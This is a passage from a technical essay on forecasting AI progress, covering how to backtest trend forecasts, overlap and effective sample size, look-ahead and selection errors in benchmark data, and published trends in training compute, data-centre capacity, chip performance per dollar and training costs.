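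The cost of using AI in research could also become a limit. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart in which daily token spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, five more doublings at that pace would bring it to $24,000 a day within about six months. Labs may also be unable to double again the share of training compute they spend on reinforcement learning, which would end one source of recent gains.

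A slowdown could also be deliberate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow their work on capabilities so that safety measures could catch up.

Shortages of power and chips are easier to anticipate than most breaks because new supply takes a long time to build. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites now under construction limit how much computing capacity can open in that time. A forecaster can compare the compute trend with planned capacity and estimate when capacity will fall short, instead of assuming that a slowdown is equally likely in any year.

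## How to backtest a trend forecast

A backtest, or hindcast, needs fewer assumptions about how a series moves than error formulas or break rates do. The analyst picks a past date, applies a forecasting rule to the data available then, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this from many dates shows how fast the rule's errors grew as it forecast further ahead. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to keep out information that nobody had at the time and to judge how much evidence the results provide.

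### The procedure

1. Before seeing any results, fix the series, the forecasting rule, the length of the fitting window, the leads, the baseline and the error measure.
2. Find the earliest date with enough past data to fit the rule. This is the first *forecast origin*.
3. Fit the rule and the baseline to data published by that date, and forecast every lead.
4. Move the origin forward one period, refit both and forecast again. Continue until there are no later outcomes to compare with.
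5. Group the errors by lead and calculate the rule's skill against the baseline at each lead.
6. Put an interval around each skill value that allows for overlap between the forecasts.

A *rolling-origin* backtest repeats the forecast from successive past dates. A fixed-origin backtest makes all its forecasts from one date, so it yields only one error at each lead. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses a fixed origin to check METR's task-horizon trend. It fits the trend to frontier models released before what it calls the coding-agent break, then compares the extended line with later models. The analysts chose that cutoff with hindsight.

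Backtest results also depend on whether the forecaster refits the trend as new data arrive. In a review of out-of-sample tests, Tashman distinguishes updating a model from recalibrating it. Updating starts each forecast from the latest value but keeps the original slope, so the forecasts never adapt when the trend's slope changes. Recalibrating re-estimates the slope at every forecast origin.

Backtests are better for measuring forecast errors than for deciding which model produced the data. Diebold (2012) complains in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that researchers use the Diebold–Mariano test to compare models, when simpler and "more compelling" methods can use the full sample. A backtest makes its early forecasts from only a fraction of the data, which wastes information. Farmer and Lafond chose hindcasting for their technologies partly because it still gives realistic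 estimates of forecast error when the model is wrong, as any simple model of technological progress probably is.

### Growing and rolling windows

A *growing* window uses all the data up to each origin. A *rolling* window keeps a fixed length and drops the oldest value whenever it adds a new one. Most practitioners prefer growing windows for short series, according to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting. Rolling windows adapt faster after a break, and their fixed length makes errors from different origins easier to compare.

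Suppose an analyst has seven years of quarterly data, or 28 changes, and starts forecasting two years ahead after the first four changes. If each forecast uses all the data available at its origin (a growing window), the random-walk formula gives a mean squared error of 24K² at the first origin and 11.2K² at the last, where K is the quarterly volatility. The average over all origins is 14.6K². A forecast made today would use all 28 changes and have an expected squared error of 10.3K², so the backtest overstates today's error by about 40%. A rolling window of four changes would give 24K² at every origin.

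One solution is to divide each error by the size the formula predicts for its window and lead, then average the results. Farmer and Lafond did this with windows of five changes, which they chose because short windows allow more forecasts.

### Counting the evidence

The price of transistors, one of Farmer and Lafond's series, has 38 yearly values. A five-change window needs six values, so the first forecast origin is year 6, with 32 later years to forecast. The next origin has 31, and so on down to one. The total is

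32 + 31 + … + 1 = 32 × 33/2 = 528 forecasts.

Only 23 of these look ten years ahead, and the 23 cover just three separate ten-year periods.

AI series are shorter. In the quarterly example, the analyst can make 17 two-year forecasts, but the six years after the first origin contain only three two-year windows that don't overlap. Consecutive forecasts share seven of their eight future shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 7/8 if the drift is known, and a single lucky stretch can produce a run of good forecasts. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) derives the general rule that averages of independent values over two windows of length W, starting h periods apart, have a correlation of (W − h)/W, or zero if the windows don't overlap. Neighbouring 36-month averages therefore have a correlation of 0.97 even when the next month's value is unpredictable.

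The *effective sample size* is the number of independent forecasts that would give an equally precise estimate. The table gives it for the mean squared error in the quarterly example, assuming a random walk with a known drift.

| Lead | Forecasts | Separate windows | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 year | 21 | 6 | 8.0 |
| 2 years | 17 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 3 years | 13 | 2 | 2.1 |

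With an effective sample size of 3.6, a 95% interval for the true typical error runs from roughly 0.6 to 3 times the measured error. A backtest could therefore show a typical two-year error of a factor of 1.5 when the true figure is above 3.

The effective sample size depends on what the analyst is measuring. For the average error, which shows whether the forecasts are biased, the 17 two-year forecasts are as informative as 2.5 independent ones. In finance, *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) uses 250 overlapping ten-day returns, which contain 25 separate blocks. For one estimate of risk, the 250 returns were as informative as about 57 independent observations.

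The same study found that overlapping samples also make risk look too low. This would happen in the AI example if the analyst measured the spread of the 17 errors around their own average. The errors share so many shocks that they tend to be in the same direction, so subtracting their average removes much of the error. The estimated variance would be 36% too low on average.

Conditions that last for years reduce the evidence further. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that a backtest's effective sample shrinks when a strategy's success depends on a persistent state of the market, but not when the strategy works equally well in all states. For AI, a record that includes only one change like the arrival of reasoning models provides one observation of how a rule performs through such a change, no matter how many forecasts span it.

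Adding more benchmarks to a backtest helps less than it seems to, because the same advance raises scores on many of them at once. If the forecast errors on ten benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent benchmarks.

### Two ways to allow for overlap

A *block bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive errors. The analyst draws blocks at random with replacement until there are as many errors as in the original list, then recalculates the skill. The spread of the skill values over thousands of draws gives the interval. Blocks preserve the correlation between neighbouring errors, which drawing errors one by one would destroy, so each block should be at least as long as the overlap.

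Resampling blocks of errors works badly when there are few errors. Seventeen errors contain only ten possible blocks of eight consecutive errors, and each resample uses about two of them. The resamples mostly rearrange the same events, so the interval is usually too narrow. They also can't include any kind of trend break that isn't already in the record.

Alternatively, the analyst can simulate *replicas*, as Farmer and Lafond did. The analyst uses an assumed model to generate a series with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one, runs the entire backtest on it, including the refitting, and repeats this thousands of times. This automatically accounts for overlap in both the fitting windows and the forecast periods. The analyst can also build skill into the simulation and count how often the backtest detects it, to learn in advance whether the real backtest is worth running.

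Replicas are limited by the model that generates them. If the simulated drift never changes, the interval leaves out the forecast error that structural breaks cause. An analyst can add breaks at a plausible rate, but two past breaks are consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 30. It seems best to report results for several rates, and to say when seven years of data can't support a conclusion about two-year forecasts.

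### Look-ahead errors in AI data

A *look-ahead error* occurs when a backtest uses information from after the forecast origin. With AI data, this can happen even if the analyst removes every model released later, because scores change after publication.

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its task-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the growth implied over a year from tenfold to 17-fold. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. A backtest of a 2025 forecast that uses METR's current data therefore relies on a trend that nobody had seen in 2025.

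Using *vintages*, dated copies of the data as they stood on each forecast date, keeps later revisions out of the forecasts being tested. The analyst must also decide beforehand whether to score forecasts against the first published value or the latest revision.

Release dates cause a similar problem. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR didn't add its task horizon until 3 February 2026. If a backtest dates the score by the model's release, a forecast made in December can use a score that wasn't yet available. If task horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 during a delay of two and a half months. Some models never get a score. In May 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement, and a careless analyst could mistake such gaps for slow progress.

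### Selection errors

Many analyses keep only the models that set a record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), for instance, fits a rival curve to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art. A forecaster can identify records as they happen, so this needn't involve later data. But a record score is more likely than other scores to have been raised by measurement error. If three equally capable models have independent errors with a 95% interval of a factor of 2 either way, the best score is on average about 35% too high. METR's models share tasks and therefore some of their errors, so the real bias is smaller. A constant bias wouldn't affect the slope, but a growing one would make it steeper, and the bias grows if the number of models near the record rises each year.

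Benchmarks also become popular because scores on them are rising, an effect similar to Farmer and Lafond's filter for improving technologies. At that filter's 10% significance level, about one in ten series with no trend would pass by chance, and a backtest on only those series would make trend extrapolation look good. To avoid this, the analyst should list every benchmark in use at each origin, including those researchers later abandoned.

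Dropping the highest scores makes progress look slower. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR in omitting task horizons above 16 hours, which are unreliable. This makes sense when fitting a trend, but in a backtest it removes the outcomes for which progress was fastest and makes any rule that predicted too little look more accurate than it was. It is better to record such an outcome as "more than 16 hours" and count a forecast of ten hours as too low.

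A backtest can also mislead if analysts design the forecasting rule after they know the outcome. If they try ten worthless rules, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test, assuming the tests are independent. Small scoring choices can also change how accurate a forecast looks. METR estimated the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours using all its tasks, and at just over 7 hours using only the private ones. A forecast of 9 hours would be 25% too low by the first estimate and about 25% too high by the second.

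*Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) warns that an algorithm can overfit to the particular order of events in the one history available, even when it is tested from a series of past dates. Researchers who design a forecasting rule for AI in 2026 already know that progress sped up and may prefer a short fitting window for that reason, even if they then refit the rule using only earlier data.

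### Forecasts published in advance

Publishing a forecast before the outcome is known prevents most of these errors. Cotra soon judged her January software forecasts much too conservative, but she couldn't widen the interval or choose a more favourable growth rate afterwards. In a hindcast, only the analyst's discipline prevents such changes.

Advance forecasts can't be evaluated until the date they predict, however, and there are few of them for AI. They usually combine a trend with personal judgement, so a miss doesn't necessarily count against the trend. Hindcasts can test one exact rule from dozens of past starting dates in an afternoon. Forecasters can combine the two by publishing the rule and its code now, running the backtest, and then using the same code to make new forecasts each quarter. The backtest gives an early estimate of the errors, and the new forecasts show whether hindsight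 made that estimate too optimistic.

### What the public record allows

Forecasts that link AI capability to training compute need systems with data on both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast capability milestones, found that the data couldn't support a forecast, and audited the data instead. The preprint covers 62 systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. He chose systems that were historically important or that he needed for the original analysis, so his percentages don't describe all AI models.

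The sample has 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and 27 closed ones. All the open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a task horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 have a task horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Only seven systems have both. An analyst who fitted a line to the first four would have three left to forecast.

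The gaps depend on what developers disclose, which has changed over time, so a relationship estimated from the seven may not hold for newer closed models.

Costa's selection probably makes the overlap look smaller than it is, because he used only scores from version 1.1 of METR's test. According to its update log, METR measured open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b with the earlier version. Including them would add systems but would require a way to compare the two versions.

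The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR. These appear to be two readings for each of 26 systems, one at 50% success and one at 80%. METR used the same tasks and methods throughout, so a flaw in either could affect all 52.

### Linking two versions of a test

When a test changes, analysts can use systems measured on both versions to convert old scores into new ones. The usual link is a straight line:

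g(new score) = α + β·g(old score) + error,

where g puts the scores on a suitable scale, such as the logarithm for task horizons. If β is 1, every score changes by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. If β is larger, the new version stretches the scale and progress looks faster.

Using seven systems that METR had measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1, Costa estimated that one doubling on version 1.0 equals β = 1.21 doublings on version 1.1, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. This would convert the post-2023 doubling time of 165 days on version 1.0 to 137 days on version 1.1, close to the 131 that METR found. But the interval is wide enough that two years of growth at the old rate could convert to anything from 23-fold to 71-fold.

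Seven systems are too few partly because one or two can determine the slope. The seven models in METR's January comparison give a β of 1.26. Five are recent, with old task horizons between about one and five hours, and the other two are versions of GPT-4, with horizons under ten minutes. Without the GPT-4 versions, β falls to 1.03, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.5. Costa checked his result by leaving out one system at a time, and β stayed between 1.13 and 1.28. Leaving out one system at a time doesn't test how much the slope depends on two similar systems, because at least one of them always remains.

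Costa also calculated that a test with seven systems has an 80% chance of detecting a departure of about 25% from β = 1. Detecting a 10% departure with the same probability would take 31 systems with similar noise and a similar spread of scores. He also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems tested on both. The slope was 0.98 on the logit scale but 1.31 in plain percentages, so even the direction of the departure depended on the scale.

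The relationship may not be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that human working time corresponds unevenly to difficulty for AI, so adding tasks could stretch one part of the task-horizon scale and not another. Costa's regression also treats the old scores as exact. Independent noise in those scores would flatten the fitted line, so the true β could be higher than his estimate.

When test developers change a test, they could improve the link between old and new scores by rerunning a panel of old and new systems that covers the full range of scores. They have to do this while the systems are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0, partly because their developers had withdrawn some of the others. It changed its tasks again for the November 2026 results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving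 rapidly*. A backtest that runs from the original scores to these results depends on two links, and its prediction intervals should include the uncertainty in both.

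## Training compute and costs

OpenAI published the first widely cited growth rate for training compute in 2018. Several others followed, and most are now old enough to check against what happened next.

### The record of published trends

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covered well-known systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI made no firm forecast. It expected cost to limit growth eventually, but thought the trend could last several more years and called it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term.

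The trend ended almost immediately. Alex Lyzhov, in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), found that training compute doubled less than once in the three years from 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three. He estimated that a training run that stayed on the trend would have been about 100 times larger than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The shortfall was probably larger, because doubling every 3.4 months for three years would have multiplied compute by about 1,500, and GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

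In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues used data on 123 systems to argue that both earlier analyses had mixed two groups of models. Training compute for most models since 2010 had doubled every 5.7 months. From late 2015, a few companies had also trained much larger models, whose training compute doubled every 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). The second estimate was based on 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slower growth could be noise.

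In May 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that compute had recently grown four- to fivefold a year and recommended that range as a baseline for predicting future growth.

The table extends each trend from the largest training run known at publication. For Sevilla and colleagues, the extension starts at 8 × 10²³ FLOP, where their large-scale series ended. Each outcome is the largest run with a public estimate at that date.

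| Published trend | Lead | Forecast (FLOP) | Outcome (FLOP) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018: doubling in 3.4 months | 1 year | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ | 12 |
| | 2 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | 89 |
| | 4 years | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, March 2022: large models, 9.9 months | 1 year | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.09 |
| | 2 years | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.09 |
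| | 4 years | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.05 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, March 2022: all models since 2010, 5.6 months | 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 |
| | 2 years | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.31 |
| | 4 years | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.61 |
| Epoch AI, May 2024: four- to fivefold a year | 1 year | 2.0–2.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.4–0.5 |
| | 2 years | 0.8–1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6–2.5 |
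| | 4 years | 1.3–3.1 × 10²⁸ | due in 2028 | |

OpenAI's trend overestimated training compute because growth slowed just as the company published it, and the error compounded. The large-model trend of Sevilla and colleagues underestimated compute. Even the fastest growth rate in its 95% interval gives a four-year forecast eight times too low. The same paper's trend for all models was off by only a factor of 1.6 after four years. It would have been a better guide because 16 large models were too few to establish a separate growth rate, even though they looked like the more relevant group.

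The errors of that pooled forecast shrank as the lead time grew, from a factor of 6 to a factor of 1.6, because records move in jumps. Until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest known run was Google's PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 raised the record more than eightfold in a day. Checked against the record a month earlier, the one-year forecast would have been off by a factor of only 1.4. Release dates can therefore cause most of the error in a one-year forecast, while errors in the growth rate matter more at four years.

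Epoch AI's 2024 article also included a backtest. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, fourfold annual growth gives 1 × 10²⁵ at GPT-4's release and 4 × 10²⁵ at the release of Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are close to Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, but Epoch AI estimated the growth rate from data that included both models and others released after 2020.

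Epoch AI reported growth rates from the earlier data alone, which make a fairer test. Before GPT-3, compute had grown 3.2-fold a year among notable models and 6.9-fold a year among the ten largest, and a forecaster in 2020 could have defended either rate. For GPT-4, almost three years ahead, the slower rate gives a forecast 2.7 times too low and the faster rate gives one 3.2 times too high. For Gemini Ultra, three and a half years ahead, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 15.

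Growth estimates also depend on which systems are included. Epoch AI left out two versions of AlphaGo, which used most of their compute to simulate games, and found that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Including them lowers the figure to 3.3-fold. Over four years, forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of 2.6.

### Compute in late 2026

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Its summary of key findings lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models have probably passed it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated the compute of Claude Mythos from the hardware Anthropic could have used. About 300 megawatts of chips perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over three months at 40% utilisation.

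If that is right, the record has grown about 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3. A forecast of fourfold annual growth from May 2020 would have been close to correct six years later, while a forecast of fivefold annual growth would have been about three times too high.

The estimate for Mythos counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which chips perform faster than the 16-bit operations in most earlier estimates. *Slowdown After 2028*, another LessWrong post, puts the largest runs of 2024 at possibly 3 × 10²⁶ in 16-bit operations, or about twice that in 8-bit ones. Switching to 8-bit operations alone can therefore look like five months of growth in training compute.

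Developers have also changed how they spend compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up its *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the trend of earlier GPT models. A compute forecast based on that trend would have been much too high, even though GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5.

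The final training run uses only part of a developer's compute. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Running finished models also takes a growing amount. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even a perfect forecast of the largest training run is now less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do.

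Fewer developers now publish the details needed to track training compute. Epoch AI once listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision and gave no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Costa's later audit found no compute estimate for any closed system released in 2026.

When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes infers its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, equal to about six months of growth in training compute. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models. The estimates are also unsuitable for studying how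 well compute predicts benchmark scores, because they are derived from those scores.

Poor disclosure can make a forecast impossible to score. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, counting only models whose compute it can estimate. If the count falls short, developers could have trained fewer large models or published less about them.

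### Seeing the hardware before the model

Training requires chips and buildings with power, so companies order chips, sign power contracts and start construction long before a training run begins. Much of this is visible from outside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites through satellite images and permits, covering an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Contracts can reveal even more. For example, SpaceX's share prospectus disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus data centres in Memphis.

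For about the next two years, forecasters can add up planned capacity instead of extrapolating past growth. Epoch AI published a timetable of planned capacity in June 2026, measuring each site in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. The largest site at the time had 760,000. Under the timetable, SpaceX's Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million from 1 July, and no site would be larger until October 2027.

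Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had reached 1.5 million by 5 November, so the timetable's figure for the largest site was 27% too low. Extending the previous trend, in which the record doubled every seven months, would have given about 1.3 million, which is 15% too low. Both were good forecasts for five months ahead, but one site is too little evidence to rank them.

The timetable and the seven-month trend differ more for later dates. The timetable has Meta's Hyperion site setting the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI gave the same size and date in November. The trend gives 5.1 million. The timetable may prove too low, because companies can still expand sites or announce new ones, or too high if construction slips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle had moved some of the data centres it is building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, although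 Oracle denied missing any contractual commitments.

If capacity doubles every seven months and every site opens six months late, the forecast is too high by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, no matter how far ahead it is made. An error in the growth rate would instead compound over time. This is one reason to prefer construction plans for forecasts one to three years ahead.

Computing capacity sets only an upper limit on the largest training run. *Slowdown After 2028*, written when Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were the newest models, predicted that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, equivalent to at least a million H100s and enough to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Construction has kept fairly close to this plan. Epoch AI counted about 510,000 H100-equivalents there in late May and expected a million in November. But the estimated compute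 of Mythos is only about a third of the post's estimate for such a site, even without adjusting for the number format. A site that fills up late in the year can't finish a long run that year, and its owner may prefer to use the chips for experiments or customers.

The same post combined the announced plans and calculated growth of 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts growth from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, or about fourfold a year. This hardware-based forecast for 2028 falls within the range of 1.3 to 3.1 × 10²⁸ for May 2028 obtained by extrapolating Epoch AI's 2024 trend.

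Several limits could come into view over the same period:

- Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they can grow faster than the total for a while. If their compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double annually and reach 100% in about two years.
- Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks this source of growth could end after 2027. Without it, fivefold growth would become about 2.9-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.
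- Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds around a year between starting a project and using it. At fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. An extra year would cut growth to about 2.6-fold.

Longer construction times would slow compute growth, but they would also make it easier to foresee.

The world's total AI computing capacity is harder to predict than the capacity of individual sites. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (January 2026) summarised an Epoch AI estimate that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). In October, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The first figure covers all installed chips and the second only new ones, but the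 different start dates also explain much of the gap. Over two years, the two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next chips.

### Hardware prices and their forecast horizon

Chip performance per dollar is the best-measured cost series, with twelve quarterly values from 2023 to 2025. Its drift is 0.085 a quarter and its volatility, K, is 0.096, estimated from m = 11 changes. These are enough to calculate an absolute forecast horizon with the random-walk formula.

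Suppose a buyer needs the forecast to be within a factor c of the outcome with 90% probability. Because K is itself an estimate from eleven changes, the interval must extend 1.81 standard errors either way. The steps are:

1. Calculate B = (ln c / 1.81K)². For a factor of 2, B = (0.693/0.174)² ≈ 16. For a factor of 3, B = (1.099/0.174)² ≈ 40.
2. Calculate the horizon, (m/2) × [√(1 + 4B/m) − 1]. For a factor of 2, this is 5.5 × (2.61 − 1) ≈ 8.8 quarters. For a factor of 3, it is 5.5 × (3.94 − 1) ≈ 16 quarters.

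That gives horizons of 2.2 and 4 years, but the calculation assumes that quarterly shocks are independent. In this series, each quarterly change has a correlation of about 0.6 with the next, because buyers take several quarters to switch to a new generation of chips. If 60% of each quarter's deviation carries over into the next, then at a lead of one year the error variance is more than twice what it would be with independent shocks, and at two years it is nearly three times as large. The table shows the effect.

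| Tolerance, with 90% probability | Horizon, independent shocks | Horizon, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Factor of 3 | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |

Even the shorter horizons may be too long. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had only five quarterly changes, with a drift of 0.012 and a volatility of 0.043. The formula for independent shocks would have given a horizon of 3.6 years for a factor of 2, but the forecast would have been too low by more than a factor of 2 after five quarters. Nvidia's H100 line had dominated spending for almost the whole period up to mid-2024, so the data contained little evidence of how much difference a switch to a new chip generation could make.

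The forecaster could have done better by looking at the chips. Nvidia had announced its Blackwell generation in March 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the first Blackwell chips offer 1.72 units of performance per dollar, compared with about 0.9 for the H100 line, which accounted for most of the spending at the time. Anyone who expected buyers to switch could have predicted that performance per dollar would come close to doubling, though they would have had to guess Blackwell's price.

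Published growth rates also failed to predict the jump. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave its estimate in October 2024. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, performance per dollar in Epoch AI's newer series more than doubled, reaching 1.7 times the level that a 30% growth rate would have predicted. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the newer series gives more weight to the chips buyers spent the most on.

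Newer chips cost more each. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the launch price of its P100 from 2016, but it performs roughly 200 times as well. Meanwhile, the price of an existing chip can fall. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 or H200 cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised the prices of some memory chips by up to 60% since September. Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar series can't show whether such increases reached buyers of AI chips, because it ends in 2025 and has only one price for each model except the H100 and H200. A forecaster who extends the 49% growth rate into 2026 and 2027 therefore assumes that shortages haven't changed it.

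### The cost of the largest training runs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold a year. Forecasts based on the two rates differ by a factor of 2.1 after two years and 4.5 after four.

The 2024 paper also cites a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the next two years. As a rough check, the compute estimate for Mythos corresponds to about 200,000 H100s running for three months, which would cost about $0.9 billion at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. On this estimate, training runs reached about $1 billion roughly two years later than Amodei expected, and no publicly known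 run has cost close to $10 billion.

His forecast looks better as a forecast of total spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's compute spending about threefold. A $0.9 billion training run would be only about 2% of Anthropic's current annual rate of spending. For financial questions, such as whether investors will keep paying for growth, the company's total spending is now a much better indicator than the cost of one run.

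Total spending can't keep growing at this rate without new sources of money. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that by the third quarter, five of the largest data-centre companies were on course to invest more cash than their operations brought in. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

### The price of a fixed capability

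Users care less about the cost of training than about what they pay for a given result, and estimates of how fast that price falls vary much more than those for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI found annual falls ranging from 1.7-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI's review of 2025 says that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of 10 or more between April 2023 and March 2025, which is at least a little over threefold a year.

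The threshold has such a large effect partly because each price series begins only when a model first reaches the required score. That first model is often large and expensive, and smaller models soon match it for much less. A series for a recent milestone may therefore contain little besides this early drop, while a series for an old milestone also includes the years of slower decline that follow.

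The fastest price declines can't last. If a capability costs $10 today, a 900-fold annual fall would bring the price to about one cent in a year and about a thousandth of a cent in two. Electricity and hardware costs will keep the price of most services well above that level. On a logarithmic scale, hardware improvement of 49% a year accounts for only about a quarter of a 5-fold annual fall in price and about a sixth of a 10-fold fall. The rest must come from sources such as more efficient models, better software and lower profit margins, none of which forecasters can track by watching construction sites.

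The spread in growth rates limits how far ahead forecasts can reach, even without random shocks. For a forecaster who must predict the price of reaching some score but doesn't know which published rate applies, the best single choice is the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how long that forecast stays within tolerance if the true rate is at either end of the range.

| Range of annual price falls | Midpoint | Within a factor of 2 for | Within a factor of 3 for |
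|---|---|---|---|
| 5- to 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, typical) | 7-fold | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.7- to 31-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, one benchmark) | 7-fold | 6 months | 9 months |
| 9- to 900-fold (Epoch AI, all milestones) | 90-fold | 4 months | 6 months |

A company budgeting for one established task can narrow the range by tracking its own costs for that task. A capability that no model has reached has no price history to extrapolate from, so one of the two wider ranges probably applies.

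## Benchmark scores

Unlike training compute, benchmark scores have a fixed upper limit of 100%. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A forecaster therefore has to predict the whole rise from near zero to near the maximum, often from a few low scores.

### S-curves and logits

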